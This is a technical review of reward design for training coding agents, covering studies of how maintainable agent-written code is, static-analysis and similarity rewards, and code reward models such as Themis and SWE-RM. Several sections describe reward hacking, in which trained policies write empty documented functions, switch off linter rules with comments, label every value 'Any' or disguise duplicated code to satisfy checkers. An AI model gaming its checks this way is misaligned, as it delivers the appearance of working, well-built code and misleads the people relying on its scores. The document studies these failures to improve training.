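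Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, where its success rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. The average drop over the 406 tasks that the four models shared was about 5.5 points. It was 8.2 points for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and about 4 for fixing bugs.

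No runs were repeated, and some comparisons were very small. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on one benchmark was two tasks out of 16. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. In the 454 cases where the two starting points gave different results, about 292 succeeded from the human code and about 162 from the agent code. The filter may exaggerate the gap slightly because it discards agent versions that happened to avoid the bug the later task was meant to fix.

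Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used a similar design with longer histories. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python repositories. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third tasks in each sequence both from code containing the developers' earlier changes and from code containing the agent's own.

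Across 1,996 pairs, the agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The table uses a stricter standard that also requires all tests from earlier tasks to pass.

| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
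| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |

In 68% of pairs, the agent's starting code already failed tests from an earlier task. The definition of success counts those failures against the agent unless it fixes them, which accounts for part of the 21.9-point gap. But even counting only the new task, these agents succeeded 7.6 points less often. The disadvantage disappeared where the earlier tests passed. The difference was +2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1) after excluding tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved and a few that Pan and colleagues could not check.

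In one example, an agent worked on a Python library for reading differences between files. It split some text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, and failed hidden tests. In the next task, it reused that faulty logic and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' code instead, it solved the second task.

### Do static metrics predict which changes will fail?

Both studies also tested whether properties of the inherited code explained the later failures. Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the cases with different results. Cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and length of the inherited code had no significant effect. The odds ratio for cyclomatic complexity was 0.92 (1 means no effect), with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.61, so the data are compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. The four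 metrics also all tend to rise with the amount of code, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate in one model.

The clearest signal in the inherited code was a change in input checking or error handling, such as returning a default value where the human version raised an error. With such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. But the regression explained little of the variation, and an LLM judge linked the failing test to such a change in only 20.6% of the cases it examined.

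Pan and colleagues tested six properties, including the cognitive complexity of the changed code, the number of extra lines and the number of other parts of the program that depended on that code. None predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers' code, though the analysis included only 36 such failures. Lower cognitive complexity was associated with more cases of the opposite result, in which the agent succeeded only on its own code, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis with 53 such successes.

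Neither study found that standard metrics predict later failures, but the two studies disagree about what causes these failures. SWE-Maintain traces them to code that already fails tests. All the agent code in CodeThread had passed the existing tests, yet its average disadvantage was 5.5 points, which is outside the range that SWE-Maintain allows for passing code.

The difference may come from the tasks. In CodeThread, the later task builds directly on the functions that the agent rewrote. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks do not depend on the earlier ones, and the developers' median change was only 17 lines. Small changes leave little room for the agent and the developer to choose different structures. The models also differed, and newer ones may write code that is easier to build on.

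SWE-Maintain contains a case where code passed its tests but its structure caused failures later. A developer made a scheduling library work with Python 3 by defining two names once for the whole module. The agent changed only the places that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later project code used the shared names, which did not exist in the agent's version, so 8 of 10 tests failed at the third task. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the agent, because the developers had written the later code for their own design. Still, an average of zero can hide individual faults like this.

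These findings are consistent with SlopCodeBench, which shows that erosion rises as agents extend their code but does not show that erosion causes failures. The share of checkpoints where agents passed the core-function tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of the problems, but the programs also grew and the requirements accumulated. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain provide evidence against using complexity and length as a general measure of maintainability. More importantly for B, neither tested duplication as a predictor, so it remains open whether duplicated logic makes later changes fail.

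### What happens after a merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests to real projects from five coding agents and from human developers, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Projects reverted (undid) 11.5% of the human changes, compared with 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

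On this evidence, merged agent code does not generally cause more trouble than human code. But reviewers had already filtered out some changes before merging, and the choice of tasks may favour agents, as with merge rates. The data also end in July 2025, so they describe older agents.

These measures have flaws that would matter if they were used as rewards. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later commits to a pull request's most-changed file, so some of those reverts may have undone a different change. Churn divides the number of later commits to that file by the size of the original change. One later commit therefore gives a churn of 1.9 per 100 changed lines for the median human pull request (52 lines), but 0.2 for the median Claude Code pull request (495 lines). Rewarding low churn could encourage larger changes.

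### What could a reward use, and what would it cost?

Tests from earlier tasks are the best supported of the measures tested so far. A training environment could give the policy several tasks in sequence, keep its code between them, and rerun all the earlier tests after each change. This would penalise the failures that caused most of the loss in SWE-Maintain, and would require only some extra test runs. But because the reward would still be based on tests, it would not separate B from A unless a later task changed the file format and the tests covered both copies.

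For B, a narrow check for duplicated logic is a better candidate than a general complexity score. The check that Ma and colleagues used to count rewritten functions works across repositories without having to be designed for each task. It takes little enough compute to run on every answer, although agents could learn to write copies that it misses. Checks like those in *Needle in the Repo* could add more precise penalties for the tasks where somebody has written them.

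A reward based directly on later changes would be much more expensive, because every answer would need at least one more agent run. DeepSeek's training run produced 512 answers at each step. In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.4 averaged $0.72 and eight minutes per checkpoint. At that rate, one follow-up task for each answer would cost about $370 per training step, or $370,000 for a thousand steps. The runs could happen in parallel, but each step would still have to wait for them. Longer histories would cost even more. SWE-CI's experiments used over 10 billion tokens, or about five million for each model's attempt at a task if those attempts account for the total.

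The result would also be noisy, because the follow-up agent can succeed or fail by chance. Suppose two versions of a program led to success rates near 50% that differed by about 5.5 points, the average gap in CodeThread. Each version would need roughly 660 follow-up attempts for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A single follow-up run is therefore weak evidence about a single answer, although training can average noise over many answers and some individual faults have much larger effects.

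Measuring success on later changes is therefore more practical as an occasional check on a score that is easier to compute. Researchers could take pairs of passing solutions that differ mainly in duplication, have agents attempt the same later tasks on both, and measure whether the agents succeed more often with the less duplicated solution. If they do not, a penalty for duplication may still reflect what maintainers prefer, but it would have no demonstrated benefit for the agents that change the code next.

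## What happens when static-analysis scores are added to the reward?

Complexity and length did not predict which later changes would fail, but they are tempting to put in a reward because they take almost no time to compute. A linter checks code against a list of rules and counts the warnings. A complexity tool flags functions above a limit. A security scanner searches for known weakness patterns, such as a database query built from text that a user typed. A reward can also include the number of lines changed, or the similarity between the policy's patch and the developer's.

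The formula that turns warnings into a score can also favour longer or shorter programs. By default, Pylint starts from 10 and subtracts ten times the number of minor warnings per statement. A program with 20 statements and four such warnings scores 8.0, and adding 20 trivial statements with no warnings raises the score to 9.0. A formula that counts warnings without dividing by length favours short programs.

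A penalty on the size of a change would lower the score of solution B, which copies 25 lines that A does not need. It would also reward leaving out input checks, which CodeThread linked to later failures.

### Adding the score or gating it

A reward can combine tests and quality in two main ways:

additive reward = pass + 0.3 × quality

gated reward = pass × (1 + 0.3 × quality)

Here the pass score is either 0 or 1, and the quality score ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a checker gives A, C and D a quality score of 1, and gives B 0.5 because it duplicates logic.

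| Solution | Pass | Quality | Additive reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.30 | +0.69 | 1.30 | +0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | +0.33 | 1.15 | +0.39 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.30 | +0.69 | 1.30 | +0.67 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | −1.71 | 0 | −1.72 |

Both rewards now score A higher than B, but B's advantage is still positive, so training also makes B more likely. Neither reward distinguishes A from C. For this group, the policy developer's choice of formula hardly matters.

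It matters a great deal when every solution fails. Suppose the policy writes these four instead:

| Failing solution | Quality | Additive reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A documented function with no code in it | 1.0 | 0.30 | +1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Creates an empty file | 0.8 | 0.24 | +0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Exports only the column headings | 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.63 | 0 | 0 |
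| Untidy, exports every row but crashes at the end | 0.2 | 0.06 | −1.26 | 0 | 0 |

Adding static-analysis scores to the reward pushes the policy towards empty functions and away from attempts that nearly work. Giving the scores a smaller weight does not help, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels out the reduction.

Groups with no passing solution are common on hard tasks. If the policy solves a task 10% of the time, 19% of groups of sixteen contain no passing solution, and if it solves the task 2% of the time, 72% do. A filter like DAPO's would remove these groups, but it would also remove groups where every solution passes. A gate keeps the all-passing groups, whose solutions a quality score could still rank.

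When Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded quality alone in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, the model learned to write empty code or comments, an extreme version of this failure. They then used a weighted sum of a quality score and the share of tests passed, with a penalty of −1 for code that does not run. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) also describes a weighted sum, which includes test results and warnings from the linter Ruff. A weighted sum reduces the reward for empty code but may not eliminate it.

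Yao and colleagues report better combined scores for quality and correctness than earlier methods in most comparisons. Their quality score for maintainability comes from MyPy, which checks types in Python code. Some MyPy warnings identify real bugs, such as dividing text by a number, while others only flag a missing type annotation. They evaluated the code with the same detectors they used in training, and the solutions in their maintainability dataset average 152 tokens. Their results therefore show fewer warnings in short programs, which have little architecture to improve.

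### A quality score in GRPO training

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, covered more kinds of fault. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is the algorithm behind the group-relative advantage. Their library runs existing tools for complexity, unused code, style, security and types, plus some checks of their own, and takes less than a second per answer. It weights each finding by severity, from 0.5 for a piece of information to 10 for a critical fault, and adds up the weights to get W:

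quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

One low-severity warning, with a weight of 1, cuts the score from 1 to 0.5. The tenth lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.09, so the policy gains most by removing the last few warnings from nearly clean code.

The full reward is 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality, where correctness is the share of tests passed. A well-formatted program with a perfect quality score receives 0.70 even if it fails every test. A well-formatted program that passes every test receives 0.50 plus half its quality score, so it scores lower than the failing program if its quality is below 0.4. Under the published formula, two low-severity warnings are enough to bring quality below 0.4, although average quality in the experiment was much higher.

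Standard benchmark problems were too simple to show differences in quality, so Robeyns and Aitchison generated 200 Python problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro and trained three small models on them. As a control, they also trained each model the same way without the quality term in the reward. The table gives scores on held-out problems.

| Model | Quality, control → with quality reward | Correctness, control → with quality reward |
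|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The paper concludes that correctness did not suffer, but OLMo's correctness score fell by more than a quarter. With the weights used, the gain in quality added about 0.037 to the reward, which outweighed the loss of about 0.026 from lower correctness.

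The models trained for quality also wrote shorter code on average. This may be partly due to the formula, since a shorter program has fewer places where a warning can occur.

To check whether the policy had merely learned to score well on the static-analysis tools without writing better code, Robeyns and Aitchison showed human experts pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models. The experts chose the solution they thought was of higher quality, without knowing which model had written it. They preferred the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

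This is good evidence that the change was visible to people and not only measurable by linters. However, in the paper's main example, the preferred code drops an unused import, adds type hints and handles empty input early, which are all improvements within a single function. Nobody asked the experts to extend the code or to judge how it would fit into a larger project.

### What a stricter gate changed

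In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, using a gated reward that a program earned only if it passed the tests and the analysers found nothing wrong. Kadam measured quality in several ways.

For comparison, models without further training used test-time selection. They wrote four solutions per task, and a ranking program kept one that passed the public tests and had few warnings. The trained models also had four attempts per task and the same ranking program, so the remaining difference should come from training.

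| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, untrained → trained | Gemma 4 26B, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.23 → 12.93 | 20.65 → 13.96 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 8.86 → 8.39 | 9.91 → 9.37 |
| LLM judge's score, from 1 to 5 | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |

Warnings fell by about a third, while the changes in complexity were within the margin of error. Scores from the LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade the code) rose by more than the margin of error only for the smaller model. Human raters, one of whom was Kadam, scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on average, which is within the margin of error of about 0.26.

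Selection alone accounted for more than half of the total reduction in warnings. With a single attempt, the untrained models produced 26.52 and 28.89 warnings per 1,000 lines. A team that mainly wants fewer warnings could therefore get much of the benefit without training, but would need extra attempts for every request.

The effect on correctness was unclear. On the HumanEval+ benchmark, training lowered the larger model's pass rate by 5.7 points and raised the smaller one's by 6.5. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, Kadam detected no difference.

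With a gate this strict, a working program with one trivial warning earns the same zero as a crash. If every passing solution in a group has a warning, the policy learns nothing from that group. The gated formula with the 0.3 weight avoids this.

Kadam's results are the clearest available comparison of reducing warnings with improving code, but they do not measure architecture directly. The maintainability tasks are mostly small, and nobody later changed the code they produced. The wider literature provides little further evidence. In Kadam's review of 628 studies, 124 trained models to improve code quality, and only 15 of these measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted.

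### Cheap ways to satisfy a metric

A policy can often remove a warning without fixing the problem behind it. For example, a function with 14 decision points has a cyclomatic complexity of 15, which exceeds a limit of 10. Splitting it into two functions with seven decision points each removes the warning, because each has a complexity of 8. But the total complexity rises to 16, and the first function must now pass its intermediate results to the second. If the split doesn't follow a natural division of the work, a developer has to read both functions to understand either.

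Other measures have similar shortcuts:

| What the tool flags | Cheap way to satisfy it | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing type annotations | Label every value "Any", which type checkers accept by default | The labels give the reader no information |
| Missing documentation | Restate the function's name as a sentence | The purpose is still unexplained |
| Duplicated code | Reorganise the copy until the detector misses it | A later change still has to cover both places |
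| Any style rule | Add a comment that switches the rule off | The original fault |

Training reinforces any change that removes a warning, so the policy can learn to exploit the tool without planning to. A one-word annotation is easier to find by trial and error than a better way to divide the program. Removing suppression comments before scoring would stop the policy from using them to hide warnings, but other shortcuts are harder to detect.

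Kadam collects cases where this gap has appeared. In one study, effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index. In another, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, a static-analysis tool. Requiring code to pass good tests rules out empty programs, but a function that passes them will still pass after being split needlessly.

### Five reward functions compared

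Some researchers use static analysis mainly to help a model write working code. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards on two diffusion language models, which fill in a masked program over many steps instead of writing it left to right. These models rarely pass any tests on hard problems, so a test-based reward gives them little to learn from.

The format reward checks that the output contains code, and the syntax reward checks that the code parses. The static-checking reward is the Pylint score divided by 10. The similarity reward compares the program with a reference solution, with 30% of the weight on matching words and symbols and 70% on matching syntax trees (diagrams of the code's grammatical structure). The semantic reward is the share of tests passed.

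The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, in that order. A problem counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass.

| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 53.9 / 60.8 / 14.9 | 69.1 / 61.9 / 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 / 57.7 / 14.0 | 68.3 / 60.9 / 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 / 58.3 / 7.3 | 67.5 / 61.9 / 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 / 61.7 / 15.5 | 70.9 / 61.8 / 4.0 |
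| Similarity | 65.7 / 60.2 / 13.8 | 70.3 / 62.5 / 7.5 |

Static checking did best on all three benchmarks for DiffuCoder, and each training attempt took 9.4% less time because there were no tests to run. But the model may not have learned much from Pylint. The format reward soon reached its maximum, so the model could learn little from it after that, yet training with it gave a HumanEval score only 1.9 points lower than static checking did. The semantic run may have gone badly, and each result comes from a single random seed.

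Ouyang and colleagues also added rewards together. DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score fell from 14.9 with the semantic reward alone to between 8.4 and 10.8 with the combinations, and Dream-Coder's rose from 3.6 to between 3.9 and 11.1. The researchers suspect that the easy rewards dominated the total, because format and syntax scores rose quickly while the test score stayed low.

That explanation is incomplete. Once every answer in a group earns the full format score, the format term disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. It should then have little influence, but adding the format reward alone lowered DiffuCoder's score from 14.9 to 8.9. Running more seeds would show how much of the drop is chance. The experiment also measured only whether programs passed tests, so it provides no evidence about architecture or whether the final code had fewer warnings.

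### Similarity to the developer's patch

Similarity rewards attracted attention in February 2025, when running the tests of many real projects was still a major obstacle to training. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided running them. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on GitHub bug reports and compared each proposed patch with the one the project had merged. A badly formatted answer earned −1. Any other answer earned a text similarity between 0 and 1 from a standard Python function:

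similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts

The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model of its size. This involved generating 500 candidate patches per issue and using tests to help choose among them. With one attempt and the right files supplied, the model solved 34.8%, compared with 29.6% for a version that learned by imitating examples. By September 2026 the best system had reached 97%, according to Kadam.

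This reward can penalise B, whose copied lines match nothing if the merged patch calls the export helper. But it can also favour C over a correct solution. Suppose the developer wrote `write_table(report.rows, path)`. C's version, `write_table(report.visible_rows, path)`, contains every character of that line and scores 0.88. A correct version that first stores `report.rows` in a variable `rows`, then calls `write_table(rows, path)` on the next line, scores only 0.64.

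Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage valid alternatives. Requiring an exact match was worse, because the policy almost never reproduced a developer's patch and the average reward stayed near zero. They planned to add execution, and the field has largely moved in that direction. For example, Masud and colleagues recommend basing the reward on execution whenever tests are available.

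Similarity remains a supplementary signal. In the comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, it worked best after training on easier problems. They used syntax trees, which makes the score less sensitive to wording but not to how a solution divides the work.

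## How well do trained reward models judge code beyond correctness?

A similarity reward scores the policy's code by how closely it matches a single developer's patch. A trained reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so it can in principle capture developers' general preferences and apply them to code that has no reference solution. Whether it can give lower scores to solutions like B and C depends largely on where those comparisons come from.

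### Learning a score from pairs

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs one number instead of the next word. It reads a request and an answer, and returns a score r. Because it learns from preference pairs, people only have to decide which of two answers is better, not how good either one is. The Bradley-Terry objective turns the difference between the two scores into a probability P that the chosen answer is the better one, then penalises the model when P is low:

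P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

loss = −ln P

Suppose a reviewer preferred solution A, which calls the existing export helper, to solution B, which copies it:

| Model's scores | Difference | P | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.2, B 0.7 | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A 0.7, B 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

In both cases, training raises A's score and lowers B's. The update is scaled by 1 − P, so it is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly (0.62) than when it ranks the pair correctly (0.38).

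The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.7, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another.

The difference in scores reflects how often reviewers agree, not how serious the fault is. If reviewers prefer one kind of code in 70% of pairs, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. At 95%, the best difference is 2.94. A trivial fault that everyone notices will therefore lower the score more than a serious one that many reviewers miss. Duplicated logic may well be a fault of the second kind, since *More Code, Less Reuse* suggests that reviewers can overlook it.

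### Themis: preferences from merged commits

Few reward models for code have been trained on anything except correctness. To change this, *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses more than 350,000 training pairs in eight programming languages, covering five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability.

About 127,000 of the pairs come from GitHub. Paul and colleagues searched for single-file commits, using terms such as "refactor", "duplication" and "unused variable" to find those about readability. They kept commits that belonged to a merged pull request and had not been reverted. Several language models then had to agree that a commit had one clear purpose and achieved it. The file after the commit became the chosen answer and the file before it the rejected one.

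A commit has no request attached, so a language model wrote one for each pair. The model received both versions of the file and instructions to write a request equally likely to lead a developer to either one.

The other pairs mostly concern bugs, security, speed, memory use or relevance to a query. Some come from programming contests, and others from correct programs into which a language model inserted bugs. The models therefore probably learn about maintainability mostly from the commits.

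Paul and colleagues trained six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Training started with about 110,000 general preference pairs, mostly about whether an answer is helpful and harmless, and then continued with the code pairs. They also made three additions to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

- A criterion prompt tells the model what to judge. About 65% of the training examples name one criterion, 20% list all five and 15% name none. The readability prompt asks about clear names, consistent formatting, modular code and useful comments.
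- A language-modelling term rewards the model for predicting the text of the chosen code. This is meant to preserve its general knowledge of code while it learns to score.
- A penalty on reward size keeps scores from drifting, which the basic loss allows.

With the last two included, the loss for a pair is:

loss = −ln P − λ × ln p(chosen code) + μ × (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

Here p(chosen code) is the probability the model assigns to the chosen code, and λ and μ set the weight of each term. The published formula gives the last term the opposite sign, which would encourage large scores. This is probably a misprint, because the paper describes the term as a limit on them. In the example, scores of 1.2 and 0.7 add up to 1.9, so the penalty is 3.61μ. Scores of 0.25 and −0.25 have the same difference but no penalty. The term therefore centres each pair of scores on zero without limiting the gap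 between them. Higher values of μ (0.1 and 0.5) lowered accuracy.

### Accuracy on five criteria

The benchmark contains 8,866 pairs, and a model is correct when it gives the preferred code the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the largest and smallest Themis models and for four older models. Athene and Skywork are general-purpose reward models, while CodeScaler and AceCodeRM were trained to judge code using the results of running it.

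| Model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |

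The best general-purpose reward models chose the more readable code in about three-quarters of pairs and did slightly better on security. Paul and colleagues call existing reward models "largely unusable" for criteria other than correctness, which is too harsh a description of these models. It is fair for AceCodeRM, and for most of the older models on speed, where the best of them scored 67.1%.

Some of the lowest-scoring models write out a verdict or a mark instead of computing a continuous score. R3-Qwen3-14B, for example, was right on only 25% of readability pairs, probably because it often gave both versions the same mark, which counts as an error here. Ties would also be a problem in training. Some of these judges use written rubrics, but marks can be too coarse even when the criteria are good.

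### What the readability score rests on

The readability result covers 1,499 pairs. Of these, 1,371 come from the same kind of commit search as the training data. The other 128 come from NoFunEval, an earlier benchmark of Python maintainability fixes checked with the static-analysis tool CodeQL.

| Model | Mined commits | NoFunEval |
|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 90.2% | 59.4% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 88.4% | 60.9% |
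| Themis-RM-0.6B | 80.0% | 65.6% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| WorldPM-72B | 71.4% | 59.4% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 64.5% | 67.2% |

Themis-RM-32B judged 76 of the 128 pairs in the outside set correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 51% to 68%, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. A general-purpose model with 1.8 billion parameters scored higher, but the set is too small to rank the models reliably.

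The training and benchmark commits come from different repositories and different years, so Themis cannot have memorised the answers. But both sets were built with the same search terms, the same kind of filtering by language models and the same method of writing requests. Any pattern this process created in both sets would help Themis on the benchmark without reflecting what maintainers value. For example, clean-up commits often delete lines, so a model could do well by preferring the shorter file. Comparing Themis with a simple rule that always chooses the shorter file would show how much of its accuracy this preference explains.

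The older models also scored close to chance on the outside set, and whether code satisfies CodeQL is a poor guide to what people prefer, as Kadam's review showed. The gap between 90% and 59% is therefore partly due to a harder or noisier test. Themis did well on some other outside data. It scored 98.3% on DebugEval, a set of buggy and corrected programs, and was right on 33 of 37 memory pairs from NoFunEval. There is good evidence that Themis can judge correctness, but the strong evidence that it can judge maintainability comes only from data built like its own.

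### How much architecture is in a single file?

Even a perfect score on these pairs would be limited evidence that a reward model can judge architecture. Moving a function to another module or removing a dependency between two modules usually changes several files, so the search would exclude most such commits. Paul and colleagues also limited each training example to 4,096 tokens, which rules out long files.

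Replacing B's copied code with a call to the existing helper could still qualify, because only the file with the copy has to change. From pairs like this, Themis could learn to score a short call above a long block that does the same work. But it is given only the request and the answer, not the repository, so it can only infer from how the code looks whether the helper exists and whether B has copied it.

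The rejected files were also written by people before March 2019. Agents may duplicate code differently, for example by writing a new helper with a sensible name and good comments. Such a copy could score well on everything in the readability prompt except modularity.

The artificial requests are the main obstacle to judging solution C, which exports only the visible rows. If a real commit changed an export button from visible rows to all rows, the language model would write a request that fits both versions, and Themis would learn that exporting all rows is usually better. That default is useful, but it would be wrong for a developer who had filtered the table on purpose.

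### What the ablations add

Paul and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed. The table gives accuracy on correctness and on readability and maintainability.

| Version of Themis-RM-8B | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| No criterion prompts | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| No language-modelling term or size penalty | 89.4% | 82.6% |
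| No extra terms and no general training stage | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| Correctness pairs only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Readability pairs only | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Five single-criterion models merged into one | 83.6% | 62.4% |

Training only on correctness pairs gave almost the full accuracy on correctness but only 62.3% on readability. More correctness data is therefore a poor substitute for data on how well code is written.

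More surprisingly, adding the pairs for the other four criteria raised accuracy on readability pairs alone from 71.1% to 86.1%. The paper attributes this to positive transfer, where learning about one kind of quality helps the model judge another. That is plausible, since a bug fix often tidies the code too. But the full version also had far more training data, and the commits for all five criteria came from the same search. The extra pairs could have taught the model to recognise the newer version of a file. Testing the two models on maintainability pairs from another source would help distinguish between these explanations.

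The criterion prompts added about four points on readability with almost no overhead. Merging separate models did badly, probably because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the scale of a model's scores. A difference of 2 may be large for one model and small for another, so averaging their parameters mixes incompatible scores.

Themis also transfers between programming languages. Its average accuracy was 85.3% after training on 50,000 pairs spread over all eight languages, compared with 81.4% after training on the same number of pairs in Java alone and 78.6% in Python alone.

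### Robustness, but only for correctness

In training, a reward model must rank many attempts by a policy, which are less tidy than pairs of human-written files. Paul and colleagues therefore had models write 40 solutions to each problem in a set of programming-contest problems, using C++, Java and Python. Themis-RM-32B scored between 97% and 99% on a measure of how well its ten highest-ranked solutions captured correct ones. The scores it gave the solutions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the test results, so its ranking was much less reliable across the full list than at the top.

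A second test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs, altered with tricks meant to fool a judge. Themis-RM-32B chose the correct program 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for a 70-billion-parameter general model from Nvidia. The smallest Themis model scored 50% to 53%, about the same as guessing. Model size mattered more on this test than on the ordinary pairs.

Neither test covers maintainability. To cover it, someone would have to repeat the second test with, for example, a comment that describes B's duplicated code as modular and reusable.

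### Votes from people who ran the code

The requests in Themis came from a language model that had seen the answers. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead built a public website where people vote on answers to their own requests. A user asks for a program and receives answers from two unnamed models. The site runs both programs and displays them at the same time, so that users do not simply favour the faster model. The user can click through the programs, edit the code and ask for changes, then vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

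Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 IP addresses. Fifteen volunteer experts also contributed. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations where the user made at least two requests and the code ran. They turned these into BigCodeReward, a benchmark that measures how often a model's judgement agrees with the user's.

Most of the language models tested agreed with users substantially more often when given the results of running the code, such as screenshots, as well as the code itself. Open and commercial models did about equally well. In one of the paper's examples, two photo gallery programs look equally reasonable as code, but only one produces a working grid of pictures.

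Part of this improvement arises because users had seen the programs run before voting, so a judge with only the code lacked information that had shaped their votes. For the same reason, the benefit may not extend to architecture. A and B look identical on the screen, so a user who judges by clicking the button has no reason to prefer either. Users could comment separately on maintainability, but this was optional. Most requests were also for new websites, games, diagrams and small tools, with no existing repository containing a helper the model could have copied.

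The votes are more promising for C. A user who wanted every row might open the exported file, see that most are missing, and vote against the answer. That vote contains information about the user's intent that the request did not. But a judge would need evidence of the missing rows, which a screenshot of the button would not show.

### Choosing one answer and training on all of them

Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model can pick the better solution. This is what matters in test-time selection, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every solution, including the bad ones.

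In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that two scorers for coding agents can be about equally good at selecting the best attempt at an issue but differ greatly as training rewards. Selecting attempts with one scorer raised the share of issues solved by 4.7 percentage points, and with the other by 4.5. When they used each scorer as the reward in training, the policy improved steadily with one, but training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

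They explain this with two properties that selection hardly measures. One is discrimination, which is how well a scorer separates correct attempts from incorrect ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0.5 for a random one.

In the table, two scorers rate the same four attempts, and the advantages follow from the group formula.

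| Attempt | Correct? | Scorer X | Advantage | Scorer Y | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.15 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −0.82 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.82 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.2 | −1.15 |

Both scorers would select attempt 1, so they are equally good for test-time selection. But Y puts only three of the four correct–incorrect pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 0.75. In training, Y would discourage attempt 2, which works, and reinforce attempt 3, which does not.

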